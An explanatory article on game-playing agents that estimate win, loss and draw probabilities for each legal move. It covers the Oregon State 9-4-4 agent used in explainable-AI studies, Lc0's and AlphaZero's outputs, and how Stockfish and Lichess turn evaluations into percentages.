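# Game-playing agents that show win, loss and draw probabilities for every legal move

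## Games, moves and three kinds of game-playing function

A game-playing agent is a program that takes a position in a game, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard, and chooses a move. Some agents return only a move. Others first estimate, for every legal move, how likely the game is to end in a win, a loss or a draw, and then choose from those estimates. Researchers at Oregon State University built a small agent of this kind to study explanations, and some large chess models work the same way. The design interests people in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable, because the choice depends on numbers that a person can read.

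Take a game of tic-tac-toe in which X holds the top-left and middle-right squares, O holds the centre and the top-right, and X is to move. O threatens to complete a diagonal by taking the bottom-left square. An agent that returns only a move might return "bottom left". That is the right move, but the output would look the same if the agent had detected the threat, copied the move from a similar game or picked a square at random. An agent that estimates outcomes could return this instead:

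| X plays | Win | Loss | Draw | Win minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 58% | 8% | 33% | +0.50 |
| Middle left | 42% | 58% | 0% | −0.17 |
| Bottom middle | 33% | 50% | 17% | −0.17 |
| Top middle | 17% | 50% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Bottom right | 17% | 67% | 17% | −0.50 |

The table gives rounded percentages for the case where both players choose all their later moves at random. Four squares remain after X's move, and the players can fill them in 24 orders. Each percentage is the share of those orders that leads to the given result. The three percentages for a move form its outcome triple. The last column gives the move's score, which is the win probability minus the loss probability and ranges from −1 to 1. Middle left and bottom middle have the same score, although one of them never leads to a draw, so a score contains less information than the triple.

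### Positions, policies and values

Much of the vocabulary for game-playing agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a position a state, a move an action, and the result of the game a reward, commonly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A legal move is one the rules allow in the current position. A policy is a player's rule for choosing moves. It may assign a single move to each state or give every move a probability of being played, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

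A policy π has two kinds of value. The state value V^π(s) is the average result from state s if play follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the average result of playing a in state s and following π for the rest of the game. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, that average is the win probability minus the loss probability, so the last column of the table above lists the action values for random play. Both kinds of value depend on π, so they can change even when the board and the legal moves stay the same. For example, if O stops playing at random and takes the bottom-left square whenever it is free, the lower four rows of the table become certain losses, and the top row becomes a draw if both sides play well.

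Counting every possible continuation is practical when only four squares are empty, but not in most games. One substitute is the rollout, or playout, in which the program plays from the current position to the end of the game, often with random moves, and records the result. Bruce Abramson tried random evaluations in Othello in 1990. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program that played many random games from the current position and averaged the results for each available first move. It had no other knowledge of how to judge a position. According to *Learning to Play*, the program did not play great Go, but it played better than random, so even crude averages carry some information about which moves are good.

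Search means examining sequences of future moves before choosing one. If each turn has w legal moves, a search that considers every move for d turns examines w^d lines, whereas a rollout follows a single line. Many programs combine the two. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known combination, gradually builds a tree of positions and mostly explores the moves that have done well so far.

In self-play, a program generates its own training games by playing both sides. Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon, is the classic example. Its neural network started with random settings, so its first games were random. At each turn, the program chose the move with the highest expected outcome for the side to move, then adjusted the network to bring its evaluations of successive positions closer together. Given only the raw board, it reached the level of an intermediate human player. It reached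 world class after Tesauro added a simple search.

### M-N-K games

The Oregon State experiments use M-N-K games, which generalise tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing a piece on an empty square of an M by N board, and the first to get K of their pieces in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. If the board fills up first, the game is a draw. Tic-tac-toe is 3-3-3. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses 9-4-4, which has 36 squares and requires four in a row. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game with an adapted version of the same software.

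Dodge and colleagues chose an M-N-K game for practical reasons. The board looks much like a Go board, but a person with no background in games or computing can learn the rules within a laboratory session. Most people also know tic-tac-toe already, and their intuition that a longer row is better is correct. Every game on this board ends within 36 moves, so the random rollouts they used to estimate the worth of unfinished positions take little computation.

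Uiterwijk reports in *Solving Strong and Weak 4-in-a-Row* that four-in-a-row is a draw with perfect play on boards from 4 by 4 up to 4 by 8, and shows by computer search that the first player can force a win on 4 by 9. So a perfect first player would always win on the board used in the studies, but neither the agents in those studies nor the people who watch them play anywhere near perfectly.

### What a network can return

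A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights, which training fits to examples. One run of the network, called a forward pass, computes an output from an input. Koujalgi and colleagues distinguish three functions that a game-playing network might represent. The table gives the number of runs each needs to compare all n legal moves in a position.

| Function | Output of one run | Runs to compare n moves |
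|---|---|---|
| State → action | The chosen move | No comparison possible |
| (State, action) → score | The score of one move | n |
| State → scores for all actions | The scores of every move | 1 |

The state-to-action function takes a board position and returns a move. Running it again on the same position yields at most another move, never an estimate of what a rejected move would have led to. Anyone who wants to know why the agent avoided a square has to build a separate explanation from outside, for example by altering the board and checking whether the choice changes.

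A network that scores one state and action at a time can compare all the legal moves, but it has to run once for each move. On an empty 9-4-4 board it needs 36 runs. In the middle of a game, there are around 35 legal moves in chess and around 200 in Go. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) identifies the main drawback of this design as computation that grows in direct proportion to the number of actions. Networks that evaluate positions rather than moves can also be used to compare moves. In chess, Go and M-N-K games, each move leads to exactly one new position, so a program can try every legal move on an internal board and run the network on each result.

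Mnih and colleagues avoided the repeated runs by giving their network only the state as input and one output for each action. Their agents played Atari video games with between 4 and 18 valid actions, and a single run produced a value for each action. These values were estimates of future game points, so an action's score need not be a probability. The Oregon State network also uses a single run, but it estimates win, loss and draw probabilities for each square.

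According to Koujalgi and colleagues, the practical benefit is that one run provides the material to answer many questions, including why the agent selected option A and not option B. A network that scores one move at a time could answer the same question after enough runs, so the difference between the two designs is computing time and convenience. Convenience matters in a display that people click through. Dodge and colleagues note that the single pass let their agent run at interactive speed on consumer hardware.

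Both Oregon State papers add that a function from the state to all the scores is harder to learn. A network that returns only a move has to get one answer right and doesn't need accurate estimates for the squares it rejects. A network that returns three probabilities for each of 36 squares has to produce 108 sensible numbers, many of them for moves that no competent player would make and that seldom come up in good games. The approach also doesn't work for games with more legal moves than anyone could list or read outcome estimates for. Koujalgi and colleagues cite a figure from DeepMind's work on the strategy game StarCraft, where a player has on average about 10^26 legal actions at every step.

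### How likely a move is, and how good it is

Many game programs display a percentage next to each move. This may be the probability that the program will play the move, which comes from its policy, or the probability that the player will win after making it. In *Leela Output*, a post on the chess forum TalkChess, Steve described a display from the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) with 75.4% beside the move e5, and asked whether the number was "a probability of victory or a probability of being played". Steve added that if it was a probability of victory, the display should also give the chances of a loss and a draw.

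The ambiguity comes from how these programs work. Lc0 follows the design of AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs in chess and in shogi, or Japanese chess. In one run, AlphaZero's network takes a position s and returns a list of move probabilities **p**, with one entry Pr(a|s) for each move, and a number v that estimates the expected result z of the game. The result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the move probabilities as the likelihood of each move being played.

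The two outputs also learn from different targets. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

Here **π** is the set of move probabilities that AlphaZero's own search produced for the position. The squared term pulls v towards the results of finished games. The other term, which does not contain the result z, pulls **p** towards the moves that the search favoured. Since the search favours moves that lead to good positions, **p** gives some indication of a move's quality, but only relative to its alternatives.

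Move probabilities must add up to 100% over the legal moves, however good or bad the position is. In a losing position with three legal moves whose chances of winning are 5%, 1% and 1%, a well-trained policy may well give the first move 90% because it is clearly the best of the three. If there is only one legal move, its policy probability is 100% even when it allows checkmate on the next turn. A move's policy probability can also be much lower than its chance of winning. If two moves both win almost every time, a policy may give each of them 50%, and a reader who mistakes that for a chance of winning will think the game is balanced.

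AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to select moves and another to predict the winner. A low probability from a move-selecting network is not evidence of a low chance of winning. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, and it helped AlphaGo win.

Some programs display move probabilities and winning chances separately. AutoGo, a Go program with a teaching mode, lets the user choose between the policy's probability for each top move, the network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move, and that estimate after search has refined it. Here, an outcome-predicting agent is one that estimates the chances of winning, losing or drawing for every legal move and uses those estimates to choose its move. An agent that computes only move preferences does not qualify, even if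 it gives a percentage for every square.

### What it means to inspect an agent

Dodge and colleagues argue that users who cannot inspect what a system does have little on which to build a mental model, or an understanding of how it behaves. They borrow the idea of inspection from software engineering, where reviewers read code to find flaws as well as testing it. A trained network has no source code of that kind, so reviewers have to check explanations of its behaviour instead.

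Inspecting a game-playing agent means finding out what outcomes it predicts, where it is wrong, and what it will do. The tic-tac-toe table at the start lets a reader do some of each. It gives X a 58% chance of winning after playing the bottom-left square and a 42% chance after playing the middle-left. A reader who notices O's open diagonal can see that 42% is far too high against a competent opponent. Someone who knows that the agent picks the highest-scoring square can also predict its move. Koujalgi and colleagues measured this ability to predict moves by showing people an agent's games, stopping before its next move, and asking which of the 36 squares it would choose.

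## An agent that predicts the outcome of every move

The agent that Dodge and colleagues built for 9-4-4 chooses a move in five steps. The program encodes the board as numbers, and a neural network uses them to predict the probabilities of a win, loss and draw for each square. A formula combines each square's three probabilities into a score. The program then rules out the occupied squares and picks one of the others at random, with a strong bias towards high scores. Only the network is learned, and the other steps are fixed rules that a reader could check with a calculator.

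### From the board to 36 triples

The network receives the board as two 9-by-4 grids, called channels. One channel always holds the agent's own pieces and the other holds the opponent's, and an empty square is blank in both. Because the channels separate pieces by owner rather than by X and O, the same network can play either side. Together the grids form a tensor, which in programming means an array of numbers with several dimensions.

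Five convolutional layers process this tensor. A convolutional layer slides a small window across the board, here 3 by 3 squares, and applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about a pattern in one corner applies to the rest of the board. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, so its values depend on a wider area. After two layers that area is 5 by 5 squares, large enough to hold a row of four. The third layer moves its window two squares at a time, which shrinks the grid. The network also uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Without a step of this kind, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can.

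Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then combine information from the whole board and compress it into 36 numbers. The network expands these into its final output of 9 by 4 by 3, and a sigmoid function keeps each of the 108 numbers between 0 and 1. Every square gets a triple, including occupied ones.

*Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that covers the same agent in more detail, describes it as a simplified AlphaZero, modified to generate explanations. The network returns win, loss and draw probabilities for each square instead of AlphaZero's move probabilities and single value. The agent also does no search, so it never examines the position that its move would create.

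### From triples to a move

Suppose that an agent of this kind has three legal moves, where the score is again win minus loss:

| Move | Win | Loss | Draw | Score | Chance of being played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 10% | +0.10 | 33% |
| B | 20% | 5% | 75% | +0.15 | 55% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 | 12% |

B has the highest score even though it has the lowest chance of winning, because it rarely loses. The formula treats a draw as halfway between a win and a loss, just as chess players do when they count a draw as half a point. As long as the three probabilities add up to one, the expected score in chess (the win probability plus half the draw probability) equals (1 + score)/2, so both measures rank the moves in the same order. A player who needed a win to take a tournament would still prefer A.

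Before choosing, the program overwrites the score of every occupied square with −1, the lowest possible value. It then converts the scores into probabilities of being played with a softmax function:

P(a) = exp(S(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(S(b)/T)

S(a) is the score of move a, the sum in the denominator runs over all the moves, and T is the temperature. Dodge and colleagues use T = 0.1. The exponentials for A, B and C are e^1 = 2.72, e^1.5 = 4.48 and e^0 = 1. They add up to 8.20, and dividing each by that total gives the last column of the table. At this temperature, a lead of 0.1 in score makes a move 2.7 times as likely, and a lead of 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely. The agent uses Gumbel-softmax, a variant that adds random noise to the scores so that the random choice becomes part of the calculation.

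An agent that always took the highest score would be simpler, but two such agents would play the same game every time, and Dodge wanted people to be able to watch the same pair more than once. The temperature still had to be low, because small probabilities add up on a board with 36 squares. In Dodge's example, 35 poor moves with a 2% chance each would leave the one excellent move with a 30% chance. If the excellent move scores 1 and the other 35 score 0, a temperature of 1 gives it a 7% chance, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 99.8%.

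The agent therefore doesn't always play its top-scoring move. In the example, it passes over B 45% of the time, and a viewer who saw it play A might wrongly conclude that the network rated A highest. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a later prototype, based on the same code, in which the agent always chooses the move with the best score and so would play B every time.

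Overwriting an occupied square's score with −1 makes the program very unlikely to choose that square but doesn't rule it out. If every legal move also scored close to −1, the softmax would give the occupied squares a significant share of the probability. A program built this way needs either another check for hopeless positions or a number much lower than −1.

### Training on random games

The network learns from rollouts. For each legal move in a training position, the program makes the move, plays the game to the end ten times and records the shares of wins, losses and draws. In a position with 20 empty squares, that takes 200 games. Dodge confirms that both players in these games move at random, so the network learns to predict the results of random play. The shares become the targets for the network's output, and the target for each occupied square is a 100% chance of loss. Training then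 adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the targets.

Brügmann's Go program had to play new random games at every turn, but the Oregon State agent plays them only during training and then uses its network to estimate how they would turn out.

The network trained on positions from 125,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. The temperature started at 20, where moves A, B and C would each have a chance of about 33%, and fell to 0.1. The early games were therefore close to random on both sides and covered a wide variety of positions. As the temperature fell, the agent increasingly played the moves it scored highly. But its opponent never improved, so the network had little practice with the positions that a competent opponent would create.

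After training, the agent won 98.2% of 1,000 games against a random player, which is an easy opponent. In Dodge's tests on the same board, four simple hand-written programs each won all 100 of their games against random play. These programs only count the lines of four that are still open, giving more weight to lines that already hold more pieces. Dodge and colleagues call their agent "nowhere near optimal", but they judged its outputs accurate enough for the sensible explanations their study needed. They acknowledge that other methods, such as search, could solve M-N-K games, but they wanted to study how people assess neural networks. All their computing took two or three ordinary desktop computers several days.

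### One recorded move

Dodge prints the full record of one decision. The agent is playing X, and it is X's turn:

```
.  .  .  X  .  O  O  O  .
.  .  .  .  X  .  X  .  .
.  .  X  O  X  .  X  X  .
.  .  .  O  .  .  O  O  O
```

X can win at once by filling the gap in the third row. X also has to, because O can complete a row of four on any of three squares next turn. The network's output for three of the squares was as follows:

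| Square | Win | Loss | Draw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winning square | 61.8% | 37.7% | 0% | +0.24 |
| Best of the other empty squares | 43.4% | 56.3% | 0% | −0.13 |
| Highest-scoring occupied square | 46.7% | 52.5% | 0% | −0.06 |

The agent played the winning square, which had the highest score by a wide margin. But the network gave the move a 62% chance of winning, when a move that ends the game in X's favour has a 100% chance. Random variation in the rollouts can't explain the error, since all ten would have ended in an immediate win. Some of the error may be deliberate, because the player's name in the record, "MiniNoiseLayer5", suggests it is one of the copies that the researchers weakened for their user study by adding random noise to the weights of one layer.

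The error also affects how the agent plays. With a score of 0.24, the softmax formula gives the winning move a probability of about 92%, so the agent would miss the win roughly one time in twelve. With the correct score of 1, it would almost never miss. The record, however, lists a probability of 1 for the chosen square and 0 for all the others, probably because the program printed the values after adding the random noise.

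The last row of the table shows why the program has to rule out occupied squares itself. X already had a piece on that square, yet the network scored it above every empty square except the winning one.

### Errors built into the design

Ten rollouts give a rough estimate. If a move's true chance of winning is p, the standard error of the share of wins in n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 10, that is about 16 percentage points. A move that wins half the time will often get a target of 30% or 70%. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

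Scores are even noisier, because a game that turns from a win into a loss changes both parts of the subtraction. If the triples for A and B in the earlier example were the true probabilities, ten rollouts of each would put them in the right order only slightly more often than a coin toss. The network's estimates can still be more accurate than its targets, because it trains on many similar positions and the random errors in their targets partly cancel out.

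How they cancel depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Dodge and colleagues chose L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the outputs and the targets. The best single guess under L1 loss is the median of the targets, whereas under squared error it is the mean. The choice matters most for rare outcomes. If a draw has a 5% chance, ten rollouts will contain no draws about 60% of the time, so the median target is zero and L1 loss pushes the network towards predicting a draw probability of zero. This may be why the recorded decision gives a draw probability of 0% for all 36 squares.

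Dodge objects to L1 loss for a different reason, which is that it treats every square as equally important. An error of 0.2 on an occupied square counts as much as the same error on the winning move, even though the program discards the occupied square. In the recorded position, 15 of the 36 squares are occupied, so they account for 45 of the 108 numbers. Dodge suggests a loss function that gives more weight to moves with a high target for winning. This would probably improve the agent's play, but it would make the estimates for bad moves less accurate, and those estimates matter to someone who wants to know why the agent rejected a move.

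A smaller problem is that the sigmoid limits each number separately, so a square's win, loss and draw probabilities need not add up to one. They do in the targets, and a well-trained network comes close. In the recorded decision, the totals range from 0.98 to 1.00. Dodge also prints the outputs for a position from training, where the totals range from 0.85 to 1.06 and a few of the individual numbers are slightly negative. A sigmoid can't produce a negative number, so those outputs must come from a version of the network without one. When the totals vary, the score and the expected score can rank moves differently, and the three numbers are harder to read as probabilities. Applying a softmax to each triple would make every total exactly one.

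The game depends on local patterns on a grid, and Dodge argues that a convolutional network of this kind should be able to play it perfectly. Scoring every square is harder to learn than picking one move, but Dodge does not attribute the agent's weakness to the size of the network.

Dodge thinks the weakest part of the design is probably how the program makes its targets. Random opponents often overlook a winning square, so the targets understate threats and the agent defends poorly. The obvious remedy is for both players in the rollouts to follow the agent's own policy. The code includes this option, but Dodge left it off because it slows training.

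Dodge tested six earlier, smaller networks, two of which, judging by their names, were trained with policy rollouts. One of these two trained for 6.5 hours and won 293 of 600 games against a set of simple opponents, the best record of the six. The other had the worst record, with 34 wins, after training for 86 hours. The two also had different training opponents, so the comparison can't show whether policy rollouts make a better agent.

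## What the displayed probabilities are probabilities of

The Oregon State agent gives each square separate probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw, many chess programs give each position a single expected score, and some networks spread probability over a range of possible values. All of these estimates appear on screen as percentages, so a reader can easily mistake one for another. Even a correctly labelled percentage can mislead, because any estimate of the chance of winning from a position depends on assumptions about who will play the rest of the game and how well.

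### Triples, expected scores and value bins

Let W, L and D be the probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw. The expected score, E = W + D/2, ranks moves in the same order as the Oregon State agent's score, W − L, because D = 1 − W − L and so E = (1 + W − L)/2. Neither measure shows how likely a draw is. For a given E, the draw probability can be anything from zero to the smaller of 2E and 2(1 − E). At an expected score of 50%, it can be anything from 0 to 100%. A move that wins three games in four and loses the fourth has an expected score of 75%, as does a move that wins half its games and draws the rest.

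Chess rating systems, which estimate players' strength from their results, make the same simplification. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) points out that Elo, Glicko and Glicko-2 treat a draw as the average of a win and a loss. In correspondence chess, about 95% of games between top-rated players end in a draw, while weaker players draw far less often. The systems do not model this difference, so the ratings of elite players can stagnate.

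With value bins, the designer instead divides the range of possible expected scores into intervals, and the network returns a probability for each interval. One reason to use bins is ease of training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier chess research in which deep reinforcement learning scaled better when networks sorted values into classes than when they predicted a number directly.

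What the distribution means depends on what the network learned to predict. Suppose the training target for each position is a strong engine's estimate of the expected score. The target is then a single number, and the spread over the bins expresses the network's uncertainty about that number. It doesn't give the chance of each result. Three invented positions, all with an expected score of 50%, show the difference:

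| Position | Win, loss, draw | Value bins |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, and neither side can make progress | 0%, 0%, 100% | Nearly everything close to 50% |
| Open fight with equal chances | 45%, 45%, 10% | Nearly everything close to 50% |
| A sacrifice either wins or loses, and the network cannot tell which | 50%, 50%, 0% | Half close to 0%, half close to 100% |

The bins don't separate the blocked position, which always ends in a draw, from the open fight, which seldom does. The triple barely separates the open fight, where the result depends on how people play, from the sacrifice, where the network hasn't calculated the result. Averaging over the bins gives an expected score, but the bins don't determine the draw probability. The exception is a network that trains directly on the results of finished games and has three bins, at 0, ½ and 1, which give the probabilities of a loss, a draw and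 a win.

### Two drawn games in Leela's output

Lc0 originally output a single value, as AlphaZero did. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that both programs counted a draw as half a win, which made the output an expected score rather than a probability of winning. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) says that Lc0 switched to separate win, draw and loss probabilities in version 0.21, in February 2019. All the project's networks since July 2019 produce them.

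The 2020 post illustrates the benefit with two drawn games from the final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, an online competition between chess programs. In game 53, Stockfish, the other finalist and generally considered the strongest chess program, showed an evaluation of 0.0 on every move from move 22. Up to move 50, Lc0's triple gave both sides solid winning chances and a draw probability below 50%. Game 71 was a "dead draw" from early on, and Lc0's draw probability reflected that. An expected score that stayed near 50% would have made the two games look alike.

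The example shows what a triple can express, but it can't establish that Lc0 was right about game 53, because a single draw is compatible with a draw probability of either 45% or 99%. Only a test over many games can show which program's probabilities were better.

Chess programs that support this output print it in thousandths, in the order win, draw, loss. The sample line in the same post gives 395, 324 and 281, which means a 39.5% chance of winning, 32.4% of drawing and 28.1% of losing. The score is 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114, and the expected score is 55.7%. Software that reads the numbers in the order win, loss, draw would show a 32.4% chance of losing and a 28.1% chance of drawing.

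### One board, several correct answers

A small tic-tac-toe position makes it possible to work out exactly how the probabilities depend on the continuation, meaning the way both sides play after the move in question. Number the squares 1 to 9 along the rows, starting at the top left. X holds squares 1 and 9, O holds 2 and 5, and it is X's turn:

```
X  O  .
.  O  .
.  .  X
```

O threatens to complete the middle column by taking square 8. As in the earlier tic-tac-toe example, random play after X's move means 24 equally likely orders, with these results:

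| X plays | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score | Result if both sides play perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 6 | 4 | +0.33 | Draw |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Loss |
| 6 | 10 | 14 | 0 | −0.17 | Loss |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 4 | −0.33 | Loss |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 4 | −0.33 | Loss |

The counts for square 8 can be checked by hand. O will get two of the remaining squares 3, 4, 6 and 7, and X will get the other two. There are six ways to divide them, with four orders each. X wins every order in which O gets 3 and 4, 3 and 6, or 4 and 7. O wins every order in which it gets 3 and 7, which complete a diagonal. If O gets 6 and 7, the game is a draw. If O gets 4 and 6, it completes the middle row on its second turn unless X has already won by taking 7, so each player wins two of the four orders. The totals for X are 14 wins, 6 losses and 4 draws.

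With perfect play, square 8 leads to a forced draw. X threatens to win at 7, so O takes it and threatens 3. X takes 3 and threatens 6, O takes 6 and threatens 4, and X takes 4, which fills the board. Square 7 gives X two threats at once, on 4 and 8, but O can win immediately by taking 8. X's 50% chance of winning after 7 exists only because a random O misses that reply three times out of four.

Other assumptions are possible besides random play and perfect play. One player may be better than the other, and either may have particular weaknesses. In the next table, a player who plays well always chooses the move with the best average result against the given opponent. In the last row, O is a beginner who always blocks X's threats, choosing at random which to block if there are two, but never notices a chance to complete a line.

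| How the game continues | X plays 8: win, loss, draw | X plays 7: win, loss, draw |
|---|---|---|
| Both play at random | 58%, 25%, 17% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| X plays well, O at random | 87.5%, 0%, 12.5% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| X plays at random, O well | 0%, 67%, 33% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Both play well | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| X plays well, O only blocks | 0%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 0% |

Each row is correct for its own pair of players, but none gives the real chance of winning from this board. X's chance of winning after taking square 8 ranges from zero to 87.5%, depending on the row. The ranking of the two moves is more stable. Square 8 has the higher score in the first four rows, which is why an agent trained on random games can still choose sensible moves. Against the beginner, both moves have a score of zero, but square 8 always leads to a draw, while square 7 gives X equal chances of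 winning and losing. X loses when the beginner blocks on 8 and wins by accident. Square 7 is therefore better if X needs a win, which is visible from the win, loss and draw probabilities but not from the score alone.

The Oregon State agent learned from random rollouts, so its triples estimate outcomes for the first row. The games people watch it play belong to other rows, because the agent favours moves it scores highly and its opponents may do the same. A displayed "62% win" therefore estimates how often the agent's side would win if both players moved at random, not the agent's own chance of winning.

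Under perfect play, every position in a game without dice or hidden cards is a certain win, loss or draw. If a network trained to predict the result of perfect play gives an outcome a 70% probability, the missing 30% can only be the network's uncertainty. For chess endings with few pieces, databases called tablebases give the perfect result, and *Road to Perfection* (Haque et al., 2021) uses them to evaluate Lc0.

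Stockfish puts both kinds of number on one scale. According to the Stockfish FAQ, most evaluations correspond to probabilities, but the engine shows values close to 200 pawns when it has found a forced route to a position that the tablebases list as won. A value of 199.50 means the route takes 25 moves. Such a value represents a known result and the distance to it, so it can't be meaningfully compared with an ordinary evaluation.

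### How Stockfish turns an evaluation into a triple

Chess programs have traditionally measured an advantage in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 once meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn, but that link weakened when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces a note on this change by the developer Joost VandeVondele. In June 2020, Stockfish had a 50% chance of beating itself from a position evaluated at +1.13. By July 2022, it had the same chance from a position evaluated at +1.67.

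VandeVondele defined the scale by game results. The Stockfish project announced that, from version 15.1, an evaluation of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. According to the FAQ, each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the underlying games, and the probabilities would differ at another speed or against a weaker opponent.

The engine can also display a full triple, which it computes from the evaluation with two S-shaped curves. Let x be the displayed evaluation in pawns, and let s be a number that controls how steep the curves are:

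W = 1/(1 + exp((1 − x)/s))

L = 1/(1 + exp((1 + x)/s))

D = 1 − W − L

The curves also depend on how far the game has advanced. Stockfish's *WDL model* describes an older version that measured this by move number. The current version uses the material left on the board. With about three quarters of the original material left, s is about 0.2. An evaluation of zero then gives each side a 0.7% chance of winning, with a 98.7% chance of a draw. At +1.00, the chance of winning is 50% by definition, the chance of losing is less than 0.01%, and the chance of a draw is almost 50%, so the expected score is about 75%.

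The developers refit the curves from time to time because the engine's internal numbers change as they improve it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces Robert Nurnberg's message about the refit of September 1, 2026, which used 109 million positions from about 2 million games between Stockfish versions from the second half of August. The refit lowered the normalising constant, the internal value displayed as +1.00, from 385 to 304, so a position that used to show about +0.78 now shows +1.00. The January refit had moved the constant only from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) records the release of Stockfish 19 four days after the September refit.

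Nurnberg notes that the refit affects only the displayed evaluations and probabilities, so Stockfish plays the same moves with either constant. It converts its evaluation into a triple for human readers and doesn't use the triple to choose moves, whereas Lc0's network produces the triple directly. Two positions with the same evaluation and the same material always get the same triple from Stockfish, however different they are to play. Today's curves would convert Stockfish's long run of zero evaluations in game 53 into a draw probability of around 99%, while Lc0 put it below 50%.

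### What an advantage of one pawn is worth

The chess site Lichess also runs Stockfish, but converts its evaluations into percentages with a formula based on human games. Lichess gives it as follows, where c is the evaluation in centipawns:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + exp(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

At c = 100, the result is 59%. Despite its name, Win% is best read as an expected score. At an evaluation of zero it gives both players 50%, and if those were probabilities of winning, the probability of a draw would be zero.

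*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) fitted the curve to Lichess games from June 2022 in which both players were rated at least 2300, a strong rating, and had at least eight minutes each. It excluded games that ended when a player ran out of time, were abandoned or finished very quickly, which left 75,000 data points. Excluding losses on time changes the meaning of the percentage, because online players often lose good positions by running out of time.

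A later Lichess blog post, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, repeats the exercise for stronger players in slower games. Its author analysed about 4,500 recent tournament games and used those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the ratings differed by less than 50 points. The best-fitting formula of the same shape has a constant about twice as large as the earlier one, 0.007545, which makes the curve steeper. The author found that this formula overestimates grandmasters' results at +3 and above, and preferred a flatter curve for large advantages.

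The table compares the two formulas with the Stockfish curves after the September refit:

| Evaluation | Lichess formula: expected score | Grandmaster fit: expected score | Stockfish self-play: win, draw | Stockfish self-play: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.7%, 98.7% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 55% | 59% | 8%, 92% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 59% | 68% | 50%, 50% | 75% |
| +1.50 | 63% | 76% | 92%, 8% | 96% |
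| +2.00 | 68% | 82% | 99%, 1% | Over 99% |

A small advantage is worth less to Stockfish than to a grandmaster because its opponent is another copy of Stockfish, which rarely loses a position it can draw, but a large advantage is worth more because Stockfish seldom fails to win from a winning position. A player needs an evaluation of about +3 to reach 75% under the Lichess formula, while Stockfish reaches 75% at +1.

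Part of the difference between the columns comes from the scale rather than the players. The Lichess data date from before VandeVondele's rescaling. Positions that showed about +1.67 in July 2022 showed roughly +1.00 on the new scale, and the Lichess formula turns 167 centipawns into 65%. If the grandmaster fit used a more recent Stockfish, as seems likely, the fair comparison at +1.00 is between 68% and about 65%. In that case, most of the nine-point gap in the table comes from the rescaling, although the blog post attributes it to the weaker players behind the Lichess formula. The September refit adds a smaller shift of the same kind. A site that kept the Lichess formula and installed the new Stockfish would raise its estimate for the same position and players from 57% to 59%.

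The choice of curve also affects how bad a mistake looks. Lichess grades each move by the drop in Win%, using

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × exp(−0.04354 × drop) − 3.1669

A move that reduces an advantage from +1.00 to zero lowers Win% by 9 points and gets an accuracy of 66%. If the site used Stockfish's self-play expected score instead, the same move would lose 25 points and get an accuracy of 32%. The results differ because an advantage of +1.00 is a slight edge for a player rated 2300 but gives an even chance of winning between two copies of Stockfish.

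A single formula also cannot fit human players of every rating equally well. Course notes from a computer science class, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), plot the results of more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated within ten points of 2000. The points closely follow an S-shaped curve whose ends flatten out at about 2.5% and 97.5%. Even players in hopeless positions occasionally escape, which a curve that runs all the way to zero cannot represent. The notes also warn that positions from the same game are not independent data points, because they share a result. The slope of the curve changes with the players' rating, so the notes raise the question "whose win expectation will you use?" Similarly, according to Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, an expected score must refer to a specific pool of players and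 a specific time control.

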